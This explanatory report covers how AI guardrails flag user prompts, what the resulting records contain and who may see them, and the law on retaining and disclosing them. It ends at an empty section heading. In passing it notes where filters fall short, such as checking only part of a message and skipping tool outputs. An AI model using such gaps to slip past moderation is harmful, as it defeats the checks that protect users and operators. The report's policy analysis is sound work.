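# Who should see and keep records of guardrail triggers on user prompts

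## What a guardrail trigger records and who could see it

A guardrail is software around an AI model that checks prompts and answers against a set of rules. It can block a message, reroute it to a different model, or let it through with a flag. A trigger is one instance of a guardrail firing. A trigger record is whatever the company stores about that trigger, which may include the text, a score, a category, the time, the account, a reviewer's notes, and the action taken.

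Companies install guardrails to keep chatbots from helping with violence, weapons, fraud or self-harm, and also for more routine purposes, such as keeping a shop's assistant from swearing. These guardrails produce records of what particular people seemed to want. The records might help someone notice a user who is preparing an attack, or help an engineer repair a filter that misfires, but they might also expose a patient's or a journalist's questions. People therefore disagree about who should hold the records, for how long, and who else may read them, and large customers now negotiate the terms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent months working out what a big bank would need with eight firms from a financial-sector risk group, as Help Net Security reports in *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. They had to settle "who holds the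 data, who holds the keys", what automated review can see, and when a human may look.

### The path of a prompt

In a hypothetical case, a small software company sells a general-purpose assistant app built on a model that it rents from an AI provider through a cloud platform. The company is the business customer in this example. A user of the app types, "Daniel Reyes weighs 80 kg. How much insulin would kill him, and how fast?"

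1. The prompt arrives at the company's own server, which holds the user's account details. The company can run a first check at this point. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a manual page from the maker of the GPT models, describes a free service that scores text and images for harmful content without generating any reply.
2. The server bundles the prompt with its standing instructions and the earlier conversation and sends everything to the cloud platform, whose guardrail applies rules that the company has chosen. If this guardrail blocks the prompt, the model may never run. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, from the manual for Amazon's cloud, has a worked example in which the guardrail stops a request for heavy metal songs, and the usage figures show zero tokens (units of text) going in or out.
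3. A prompt that passes goes to the model. The provider may apply classifiers of its own here, depending on whose systems the model runs on.
4. The answer comes back by the same road and the guardrails check that as well. If it fails, the user gets a stock apology in its place.

Which companies are involved depends on how the user reaches the model. A personal ChatGPT account involves no business customer, and OpenAI runs an internal version of its moderation classifier on prompts, answers and uploads, as OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* explains. A company can buy access to Claude in several ways, and its choice determines where stored data ends up. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's platform for rented models, Amazon is the data processor (the firm that handles data on the customer's behalf), according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Anthropic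 is the processor on a similar service, Claude Platform on AWS. Two apps could therefore send the insulin question to the same model through the same cloud brand and leave records with different companies.

The absence of a trigger proves little, because guardrails don't check everything. In the interface AWS describes, the guardrail skips what outside tools send back to the model. If a developer marks part of a message for checking, most filters ignore the rest. In the heavy metal example, the guardrail covered 39 of 72 characters.

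### From text to trigger to case

Classifiers do most of the checking. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, usually by giving each category a number. OpenAI's moderation classifier has thirteen categories, including harassment, violence and self-harm, and gives each a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means more confidence that the input contains that kind of material. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which the classifier flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it does not. The violence flag is correct even though the film puts nobody in danger, because the category covers any content that depicts death, violence or injury.

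A threshold is the cut-off at which software acts on a score. Amazon's classifier uses words instead of decimals, rating each message NONE, LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH in each category, and the customer sets a filter strength. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a low-strength filter blocks only messages rated HIGH, a medium-strength filter also blocks those rated MEDIUM, and a high-strength filter also blocks those rated LOW. If the insulin question rates MEDIUM for violence, it is blocked at a company with a medium-strength filter but passes at one with a low-strength filter. OpenAI keeps upgrading the model behind its service and warns developers that rules built on its scores may need recalibrating, so a 0.7 from the spring is not quite the same measurement as a 0.7 from the autumn.

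A guardrail can trigger without blocking anything. Microsoft lets customers of its Azure cloud stop a filter from blocking content and still receive its annotations (category, severity, and whether the content was filtered). Even a model's refusal may be flagged if it discusses the harmful subject.

Software then checks for repeated triggers. Microsoft describes a step called abuse pattern capture, which considers how often harmful content appears in a customer's prompts and answers and how severe it is. OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 model into risk levels, and an organisation that repeatedly reaches the high ones gets an error and a warning email, then loses access if the requests continue. Business customers can also check their own logs for repeated triggers. Elastic offers security teams a ready-made rule, *Unusual High Confidence Content Filter Blocks Detected*, which runs every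 ten minutes and raises an alert if it finds repeated high-confidence blocks in the past hour of guardrail logs.

The last step in this chain is human review, in which a person reads the flagged content to decide what it means and what to do. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. Trained staff look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They may dismiss the flag, find a breach of policy, or escalate. A limited subset of cases gets a deeper investigation under structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists reports from other users as a source of cases, so a case can begin without a guardrail trigger.

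### Four layers of record

Each of these stages can leave something in storage:

- The business customer's application can keep everything: prompt, answer, account name, time, and any scores it asked for.
- The cloud guardrail keeps what the customer switches on. Google Cloud's *Configure logging*, about a guardrail product named Model Armor, describes a setting that makes the logs include the prompt, the response, the verdict and some metadata.
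- The provider may keep abuse monitoring logs, which at OpenAI can contain prompts and responses as well as data derived from them, such as classifier outputs.
- A case adds its own entry. The version that a customer can retrieve, according to OpenAI's *Safety*, has a case number, a time, an identifier for whoever the case concerns, the type of notice (a warning or a deactivation) and sometimes a reason.

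It helps to sort all this by how much of the person remains in it.

| Layer | What it holds | The insulin question at this layer |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The words of the prompt and the answer | The question in full, and the refusal |
| Identified safety signal | Category, severity and time, tied to a known account | Violence, medium, 22:41, account r.lindqvist |
| Coded signal | The same, with a code in place of the identity | Violence, medium, 22:41, user 7f3a91 |
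| Aggregate count | Totals across many users | 212 violence triggers in November |

OpenAI asks business customers to send a coded "safety identifier" with each request, and recommends making it by hashing the user's email address or username. Hashing turns a piece of text into a fixed string of characters that is hard to reverse. The same email always produces the same string, so the identifier gives OpenAI what it calls a stable way to trace activity back to an individual end user. The provider can cut off user 7f3a91 without learning a name, while the business customer, which made the code, can look the name up. Gateways that pass traffic between customers and providers also handle these codes. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes one that forwards them to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

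In practice, the layers are not fully separate. Google's setup for corporate users writes detailed safety findings to one log, without the user's identity, and writes the identity to a second log, but the same session token appears in both. Google Cloud's *Correlate Model Armor logs with Gemini Enterprise logs* supplies a short script that joins the two, so an administrator with access to both logs can match findings to users in about a minute. A signal can also contain content, because several guardrails store the exact words that triggered them. Even a count isn't anonymous when a team has only three members.

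### An invented trigger record

AWS's *Test your guardrail* documents the trace that Amazon's guardrail returns when a customer asks for one, and AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* lists values that the guardrail's content-filter fields can take. The record below is invented, but the guardrail's part of it follows that format. The trace doesn't identify the user. The last five rows are what an app company would plausibly add.

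| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Content filter: type | VIOLENCE | Category that the classifier assigned |
| Content filter: confidence | MEDIUM | How sure the classifier was |
| Content filter: strength | MEDIUM | The company's threshold; at LOW the prompt would have passed |
| Content filter: action | BLOCKED | What the guardrail did |
| Personal information: type | NAME | A second filter found a person's name |
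| Personal information: match | Daniel Reyes | The name itself |
| Coverage | 73 of 212 characters | How much of the message the guardrail examined |
| Time | 17 November 2026, 22:41 | Added by the app |
| Account | r.lindqvist | Added by the app |
| Prompt | The insulin question in full | Added by the app |
| Earlier triggers that day | 2 | Added by the app |
| Status | Waiting for human review | Added by the app |

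An ordinary web server log holds an internet address, a time, the page requested and whether the request succeeded. From that, a reader would learn that somebody used the app at 22:41. The trigger record adds what r.lindqvist asked and a judgement about it. If the company deletes the prompt but keeps the label, a later reader will see a violence flag on the account and be unable to check why it was applied. Some labels come close to describing the person. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists the category "self-harm/intent", which covers content in which the speaker expresses that they are harming themselves or intend to. Next to a name, that label reads like a medical note. A trigger log contains only messages that looked alarming, so merely being in it can count against someone, including Daniel Reyes, who may never have opened the app.

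When an AWS filter masks a name in an answer, it still writes the unmasked name into the trace, which is the only place where a customer can see that masking happened. In its manual, AWS therefore tells customers to treat the trace as sensitive data and not to log it with ordinary responses.

The record does not establish what the user meant to do. The insulin question could come from a novelist writing about a character, a nurse panicking after a dosing error, a security tester paid to find out whether the app answers, or someone who wants Daniel Reyes dead. The guardrail would record the same information in all four cases. The classifier's confidence concerns whether the text belongs in a category, not how likely its writer is to hurt anyone. OpenAI says it has people review the context because automated systems may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance". OpenAI's *Misalignment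 monitoring*, which concerns AI agents that carry out tasks for a user, states that a flag calls for a review of the agent's actions and does not establish that the user violated a policy.

The evidence that would distinguish a nurse from a poisoner is mostly in the rest of the conversation. This creates an awkward trade-off, because a reviewer who wants to clear an innocent user usually has to read more of what that user wrote.

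### Who could look

Quite a few people and institutions might want to see r.lindqvist's record, or some layer of it:

- The user normally sees only the refusal, though someone whose account OpenAI has banned can appeal.
- The business customer can read its own logs, and its administrators can sign up for safety alerts from the provider, as OpenAI explains.
- The cloud company may hold the stored data when the model runs on its platform.
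- The provider's reviewers read flagged content to decide whether to dismiss it, warn, ban or escalate.
- Other providers might want an abuse signal, such as a hashed identifier or a description of a technique, in case the same person turns to them next.
- The police may receive a referral, which is a provider's own decision to pass on information about a user, or may come asking with legal papers.
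- Courts may want the record as evidence in a criminal case or a lawsuit.
- Regulators may want to check whether a company's safeguards work as it claims.
- Researchers, including people who investigate AI incidents, want to learn how misuse happens and how often filters get it wrong.

### Zero data retention

Some business customers avoid part of this through a zero data retention (ZDR) contract, under which the provider does not store prompts and answers after processing them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that its staff cannot review the content either. The guardrails still check each exchange as it is processed.

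Zero data retention (ZDR) applies only to the content layer, with exceptions. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers under these arrangements, and may store inputs and outputs where necessary to comply with the law or combat misuse. OpenAI retains images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, for manual review and reporting. It may also withdraw ZDR on particular models from particular customers, after written notice, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read what the classifiers flag.

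In August 2026 OpenAI previewed an extension, Private Safety Processing, that splits the layers between OpenAI and the customer. The content is stored either on systems that the customer controls or on OpenAI's systems under encryption keys that the customer controls. Automated systems search it for patterns across many exchanges. When they find one, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity, while the customer receives the full alert and can choose to share more with OpenAI.

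A zero data retention (ZDR) contract binds only the provider. If the company behind r.lindqvist's app has one, the provider discards the insulin question within moments, but the company's own server may still have it, along with the name, the time and the label.

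## What the law says about deleting, keeping and handing over the records

Most of the laws that apply to trigger records were written for other things, such as customer databases, stored email and lawsuits between companies. Some limit how long a company may keep a record, some forbid the company to delete it, and some control who may receive a copy. Which laws apply depends on where the user and the companies are. Suppose r.lindqvist, who typed the insulin question, lives in Stockholm, the app company is Swedish, and the provider is American.

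### Limits on keeping

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers any information about an identifiable person. Storing, reading, passing on and erasing such information all count as processing it. The two principles that matter most for trigger records are data minimisation, which allows a company to hold only what it needs for a stated purpose, and storage limitation, which allows it to keep that information in identifiable form only while the purpose lasts. Neither principle sets a number of days, so a company must be able to justify the period it chooses, whether that is 30 days or two years.

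That duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and not on its processor. The app company is the controller of its own logs. Under an undated version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic is the controller for people who use its consumer products, while a business customer is the controller for data that Anthropic processes on that customer's behalf. But under the GDPR, a processor that sets its own purposes becomes a controller for that processing, as a provider might if it decided for itself to search a customer's traffic for poisoners and keep what it found. One insulin question could therefore have two controllers with two retention periods, and r.lindqvist, who may not know which model the app runs on, would have to write to both.

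A controller also needs a legal basis. Consent works poorly for misuse detection because a poisoner would withhold it. Companies tend to rely on "legitimate interest" instead, and Anthropic's policy lists detecting misuse, fraud and abuse as one such interest. JD Supra's *GDPR* sets out the three-step test for legitimate interest, which the controller must document. The test might go as follows if the app company wanted to keep the complete record of the insulin question, including name and text, for a year.

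1. *Is there a legitimate interest?* Stopping an app from helping with a poisoning should pass easily. The GDPR's own examples include fraud prevention and network security, as PPC Land's *EDPB's damning digest* notes in an account of decisions collected by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body that brings together Europe's privacy regulators. Secrecy can still sink the company at this step. The same article describes a Lithuanian case about "shadow blocking", which means restricting users without telling them, in which a court found the practice contrary to the GDPR's principle of lawfulness.
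2. *Does the company need the data?* Blocking the prompt requires no storage at all. A reviewer needs the text, but only until the case closes. Spotting a run of triggers takes a category, a time and a code, for as long as the company looks back when it searches for runs. None of this takes a year of full text under a real name. The company's plan fails here, and a shorter, thinner version of it survives.
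3. *Do the person's interests override the company's?* The text is private, the user may not expect anyone to read it, and a nurse who panicked over a dosing error could suffer badly from a mistaken flag. Daniel Reyes, the man named in the prompt, has interests that point both ways: he would want somebody to notice a threat, and would rather not have his name and weight in a stranger's log. According to National Law Review, the EDPB has cautioned that some security measures involve intrusive analysis of messages, which affects the balance. A clear notice to users, a small group of reviewers and automatic deletion after a dismissed flag would all help the company.

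On these facts, the company could probably keep the text until a reviewer has finished, and a coded signal for some weeks after that, though a regulator could reasonably object to the extra weeks.

Article 9 of the GDPR adds a requirement to this test for "special categories" of data, such as health, sex life, religion and political opinion. To process them, a controller needs an extra ground, such as explicit consent or a national law serving a substantial public interest. Legitimate interest is not on the list. OpenAI's label "self-harm/intent" very probably counts as health data once it is linked to a name. The guardrail itself creates this problem, because its classifier turns the company's unread text into a searchable list of people who may be suicidal. Europrivacy reports that the EDPB, in draft guidelines that were open for comment until 30 October 2026, insisted that Article 9 has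 no general exemption.

Article 10 is even stricter about data "relating to criminal convictions and offences". Outside official control, a company may process such data only where EU or national law authorises it with safeguards. A record that a user was "flagged for weapons" may count as such data. The UK regulator's guidance on the equivalent British provision, ICO's *What is 'criminal offence data'?*, includes suspicions and allegations. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has also read Article 10 broadly, holding in *Latvijas Republikas Saeima* (2021) that it covers penalty points for traffic offences. The concept came up again at the CJEU in *AR v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (July 2026), a dispute over publishing the names of people who broke anti-doping rules.

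In both of those cases, an official body had already made a finding about a person. A weapons flag is a finding about a piece of text, and asking how a rifle works is legal, so Article 10 probably doesn't cover the bare label. It probably does cover a reviewer's note such as "appears to be planning to kill D. Reyes", because the note accuses an identifiable person of a crime. If so, the strictest rule starts to apply at about the time the record becomes useful to the police, and national law then determines whether the company may keep the note. In Britain, the ICO explains, the company would need to meet one of the conditions in a schedule to the Data Protection Act 2018, one of which covers preventing or detecting unlawful acts.

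r.lindqvist can ask for a copy of the record whatever its category. In principle that includes the label and the reviewer's notes, since a judgement about a person is that person's data too, although national laws can restrict access to protect an investigation. r.lindqvist can also ask for erasure, or object to processing based on legitimate interest, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to go on. A live inquiry into a possible poisoning would qualify; a dismissed flag probably would not. Daniel Reyes has similar rights, but would first have to learn that the record exists.

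Article 22 also restricts decisions that software makes alone, if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Blocking one message is unlikely to have such effects, but automatically closing an account that somebody needs for work might. A risk score that other organisations rely on might also be covered, because the CJEU held in 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself be the decision when a lender relies heavily on it. Companies therefore have a legal reason for human review as well as a practical one.

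The European Commission tried to loosen some of these rules in its Digital Omnibus package. One proposal would have made data "personal" only for an organisation that can realistically identify the person, which might have taken user 7f3a91 out of the GDPR while the provider held the code. Another would have expressly recognised legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI processing. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), the compromise text circulated in the Council, where the member states negotiate, dropped both proposals on 21 May. The GDPR part of the package was still before the Council in June, well behind the part on AI, and the existing GDPR text continues to apply. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an earlier round of deletions but still called for the whole package to be rejected.

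### Duties to keep

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires some records to be kept. Makers of "high-risk" systems must build in automatic logging of events. They and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. High-risk mostly means a listed use, such as screening job applicants, deciding who gets credit or marking exams. A general chatbot is not on the list, so the Act does not oblige the app company to keep the insulin question. If the company adapted its assistant to rank job applicants, the logging duty would apply. Even then, the logs are for tracing risks and monitoring the system's operation, which does not necessarily require a transcript of every conversation.

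The timetable for these duties has also moved. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, which is why the EU fast-tracked the AI half of the omnibus, according to ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026). The Commission had proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. Member states' representatives confirmed a compromise text on 13 May, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*.

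In the United States, the strongest duty to keep content concerns child sexual abuse. A provider that learns of apparent abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit clearing house, and preserve the reported content for a year. The period was 90 days until Congress changed the law in 2024. Providers don't have to search for such material, but they learn of it, and so must report it, when a guardrail flags an upload and a person confirms the match. This is why OpenAI's zero data retention terms make an exception for such images. American police can also ask a communications provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they apply for a warrant or court order.

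Canada may soon go further with Bill C-22, which would require electronic service providers to maintain the technical means for the police and the intelligence service to obtain information. The bill also provides for compulsory retention of metadata, meaning data about a communication rather than its words. The Senate's national security committee finished reviewing the bill on 25 November 2026. Geist (2026), in *Doubling Down on Metadata*, reports that the committee sent it back to the full Senate with 11 amendments. One of them, passed by 10 votes to 2, would require the use of the powers to be "necessary and proportionate". The committee rejected an amendment that would have limited retention to metadata that providers already collect, and a motion to reopen the issue failed on a 6–6 tie.

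The law professor Michael Geist, a critic of the bill, concludes that a company whose service does not collect such data would have to start collecting it or leave Canada. Whether this would apply to AI companies probably depends on which providers the government's regulations specify. The time of the insulin question and the account it came from look like metadata. The label "Violence, medium" is harder to classify because it describes what the message was about.

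### The New York Times orders

A court can suddenly override a retention period, as happened to OpenAI in 2025 in a copyright case unrelated to safety. The New York Times and other news publishers allege that people use ChatGPT to read their articles without paying, and argued that these people are especially likely to delete their chats. In January 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in the federal court in Manhattan, refused to order "wholesale preservation" of ChatGPT's logs. She asked instead whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

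By May 2025 the judge in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* had received no commitment from OpenAI to preserve its output logs. On 13 May, Wang (2025) directed the company to preserve and segregate, until further notice, all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or "numerous privacy laws and regulations" might require it.

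In a letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) objected that the order would force it to disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. At a hearing on 27 May, Wang tried to ease concerns by describing the order as "not forever", according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). OpenAI then took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein. In its brief, OpenAI (2025) argued mainly that the publishers had produced no evidence that deleted chats were more likely to contain their articles than the tens of billions of chats it still had, and that months of engineering and the loss of users' trust were out of proportion to a speculative benefit. Stein disagreed on 26 June. He thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they have infringed copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI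 Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists those affected by the order as users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and business customers who use its API (the interface through which developers' software uses the models) without a zero data retention agreement. The order did not affect Enterprise and Edu customers. It also did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve.

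The S.D.N.Y.'s *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), agreed to by both sides and docketed on 9 October, ended OpenAI's duty to save new chats as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving chats from accounts linked to several dozen listed web domains, wherever the users were. OpenAI says that the stored chats date from April to September 2025 and that only a small, audited legal and security team can access them.

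Besides requiring OpenAI to preserve chats, the court ordered it to hand some over to the publishers. The publishers had asked for 120 million chats but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI changed its mind and proposed to search the sample for the publishers' works and hand over only the matches. Wang rejected that proposal in November, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026 (National Law Review, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, 2026). The judges reasoned that the whole sample was relevant because even chats that reproduce no articles can show whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers, which bears on OpenAI's fair-use defence. Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but thought three safeguards sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting what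 the parties may do with the material. He also distinguished ChatGPT's users from the targets of a wiretap because the users had submitted their words voluntarily.

The random sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). A random sample of that size must contain many conversations about illness, crime and suicide. OpenAI has since complied. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes a process for removing or masking personal information, and controls designed to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant material. Removing names helps less when the story as a whole identifies the speaker.

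In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million chats, which *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes as anonymous and recently discovered. The plaintiffs wanted these chats in particular because, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), they date from before OpenAI installed a filter that stops ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles. Opponents in court may therefore want to compare what a model did before and after a guardrail existed, which gives records a value as evidence that the safety team never planned for.

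### Handing records over

The main American statute on disclosure is the Stored Communications Act (SCA) of 1986. According to Lawfare, it punishes unauthorized access to stored communications, restricts what providers may disclose, and sets out how the government can compel disclosure. A covered provider may not reveal the contents of a user's communications unless an exception applies. Police who want the contents normally need a warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause. The requirements for obtaining subscriber details and connection records are less strict.

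One exception allows a provider to go to the authorities unasked if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. OpenAI's "imminent and credible risk" test for notifying the police is close to this wording. The Act permits such a disclosure but doesn't require it. The insulin question alone probably wouldn't qualify, since a novelist could have typed it. If r.lindqvist had added that Reyes was coming to dinner tonight, a reviewer could have acted at once.

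All this assumes that the Act covers chatbot companies, which Congress could not have had in mind in 1986. The Act applies to services that let users send or receive electronic communications and to services that offer the public computer storage or processing. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that prompts and answers are plainly "contents". For two decades, courts have treated the traffic between a browser and a website as communication, although no person is at the other end. She finds some support in a federal warrant application for OpenAI's records, which cites the Act in one paragraph, but concedes that the agent may have copied an old template.

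The Act may not protect AI chats. Its part on storage and processing protects contents only where the provider may not use them for other purposes, and AI companies often reserve the right to train on chats or study them. In a 2024 case about Snap and Meta, a California appeals court held that the Act does not protect messages that a company may also read for its own business purposes. The state's supreme court then took up the ruling for review. The New York Times orders also cast doubt on coverage, since the Act has no exception for civil discovery, yet OpenAI has had to give millions of chats to its opponents.

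If the Act does not apply, a provider is freer to volunteer a user's chats to the police, and the user loses a statutory protection. If it does apply, it may cover more than companies assume, because "contents" includes information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. The label "violence, medium" therefore seems to count as contents too, which would complicate any plan to pass such labels to the police or to other AI companies.

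Besides the statute, the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government. Under the "third-party doctrine", people lose its protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) reported finding no federal ruling on whether the doctrine applies to chatbot histories. A month later, the Supreme Court decided Chatrie v. United States, which concerned a "geofence" warrant, a warrant for a company's data on which phones were near a place at a certain time. The court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining the location data was a search, and it refused to treat ordinary phone use as giving up privacy. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, think the reasoning also applies to chat logs, especially when combined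 with an earlier appeals court ruling that protects stored email, but they acknowledge that Chatrie alone does not settle the question.

Investigators have mostly used warrants anyway, and OpenAI's policy demands one for content. Only a few cases are public:

- In September 2025 federal agents investigating child exploitation knew a suspect only by an online username. The suspect had told an undercover agent about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. Prosecutors obtained a warrant that identified the account by that prompt and ChatGPT's reply.
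- The FBI obtained a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI in a stalking case. It already knew the suspect, and had found visits to Grok in the browser history of a seized laptop, according to lecture slides from Stanford.
- Richard Kim, a former chief executive charged with defrauding investors, tried to block a demand to OpenAI for his chats in June 2026. Lee (2026), in *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege*, reports that the judge first told OpenAI to hold off. She then let the warrant stand, while leaving Kim free to claim privilege over particular items.

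The Sherlock Holmes warrant sought a single person, but the same method could produce a list of everyone who typed something. The Congressional Research Service calls this a reverse warrant, and one federal appeals court has rejected its geofence version as a "general warrant", the kind of open-ended search the Fourth Amendment forbids. Trigger records would make reverse demands much easier to answer. Without them, finding everyone who asked about insulin overdoses means searching an enormous archive, whereas a log with a category column needs a single query. Pfefferkorn points out that once Google began to comply with geofence warrants, they grew to over a quarter of all the warrants it received in the US, until it changed how it stored location data and could no longer answer them.

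The first ruling on whether legal privilege protects a user's chats with an AI model went against the user. Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude to work out his defence, and agents found about 31 of the resulting documents when they searched his home. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, held that attorney-client privilege did not cover them, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy told users that the company might disclose their data, including to government authorities. The doctrine that protects lawyers' preparations for a case did not apply either, since no lawyer had asked Heppner to do the work. The reasoning on confidentiality is uncomfortable for safety teams, because users' claims to confidentiality become weaker the more openly a provider tells them that it may read and report their chats.

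Other courts have given more protection, mostly to people who represent themselves in civil cases. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* counts at least eight opinions in about four months. Several treat a chatbot as a tool, so using one does not waive the protection for legal preparation, and in one case the court quashed a subpoena to OpenAI for a litigant's ChatGPT materials. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* reports that a judge blocked another such subpoena on 4 June 2026. All the rulings in Baker Donelson's survey come from trial-level courts and do not bind other courts. They also protect only preparation for litigation, so they do not help the novelist, the nurse or the security tester who typed the insulin question.

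Under PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, a company may disclose personal information without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. If the person the information is about is alive, the company must then tell them in writing without delay. A company may also disclose information to the authorities on its own initiative when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to an offence that someone has committed or is about to commit. Neither exception requires the company to disclose anything.

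### Where the duties collide

Suppose that r.lindqvist had asked the same question on a personal ChatGPT account in June 2025 and then deleted the chat. The GDPR gives people a right to erasure, with an exception for legal duties to keep data, but those duties must come from EU or member-state law, so an American court order does not qualify. OpenAI could have cited a different exception, for data that is necessary to a legal claim, though it was telling Judge Stein at the time that these chats were useless to the claim. On its public page, OpenAI responded to the question of whether the order violated the GDPR by saying that it had to follow the law and that the demand did not meet its privacy standards. The American order required OpenAI to keep chats that Europeans had asked it to delete for four months, until the September agreement ended that requirement for European chats.

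In Canada, a company that reports someone to the police under PIPEDA's emergency exception must promptly tell that person in writing, which could alert someone the police are trying to approach quietly. The exception for offences doesn't require this notice, but the company needs reasonable grounds to connect the information to an offence, and a single trigger may not provide them.

Under the American rules on child abuse, a US provider must preserve reported material for a year. The Swedish app company, a European controller, has no such duty under American law and must justify every week it keeps its own copy.

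So far, the simplest way to avoid such conflicts has been to store nothing, which is why the New York Times order did not affect customers with zero data retention. Bill C-22 could remove that option for metadata. Canadian officials told senators that limiting retention to what providers already collect would undermine one of the bill's key goals. A senior national police officer said that it "becomes problematic" when a provider says that collecting the data does not fit its business model.

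## The case for keeping as little as possible

Storing nothing spares a company these legal conflicts, but most people who argue for it have the users in mind. They include civil-liberties groups such as EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation), scholars of privacy law, and engineers who build assistants whose operators cannot read the chats. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People tell chatbots things that they tell nobody else.
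2. A stored record of those things will sooner or later reach someone the user never had in mind, because a thief takes it, a court demands it or the company finds another use for it.
3. People who expect to be watched stop asking, including some who badly need an answer.
4. Software can refuse a dangerous request on the spot without anyone keeping the request.

Companies should therefore block the dangerous answer and store nothing that identifies the asker.

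Few people hold the strictest version of this view. EFF wants AI companies to minimise the data that police could reach, fight bulk demands in court, warn users before complying with a legal demand, and publish counts of the demands. It does not ask them to end safety checks. The law professor Theodore Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for conversations that the provider would keep only briefly, never use for training or advertising, and let staff read only in narrow cases with the user's consent. Barczentewicz's *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat* goes furthest, arguing that a guardrail should refuse inside a sealed computer and report nothing to anyone.

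### What people type

Much of the evidence for the first premise comes from mental health. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* reports a nationally representative survey in which 19.2% of American adolescents and young adults, or about 8 million people, had asked a chatbot for mental health advice as of 2025. That is close to the share who receive counselling. About 5 million of them had told nobody that they used a chatbot this way. They may still have told somebody about the problem itself, since respondents who had recently discussed their mental health with a doctor were more likely to use a chatbot for advice.

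In DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something that they kept from people close to them. DuckDuckGo is a search company that markets itself on privacy, so it has an interest in the result. It ran the survey itself in June 2026, with 1,944 American adults from an online panel, and did not weight the results, according to PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* (2026).

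People give two reasons for confiding in chatbots, and storing records affects each differently. Some want secrecy. A reader quoted in Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) values ChatGPT partly because "it leaves no trace and generates no paperwork", which is untrue of an ordinary account. People who confide for this reason have a lot to lose from a trigger record. Others want to avoid being judged by a human or burdening one. A participant in *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, a study of adolescents who self-injure, found a chatbot easier to open up to "because you know it's not human". These users might not mind a log that no one reads, but a human reviewer would bring back what they were avoiding.

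### How stored chats get out

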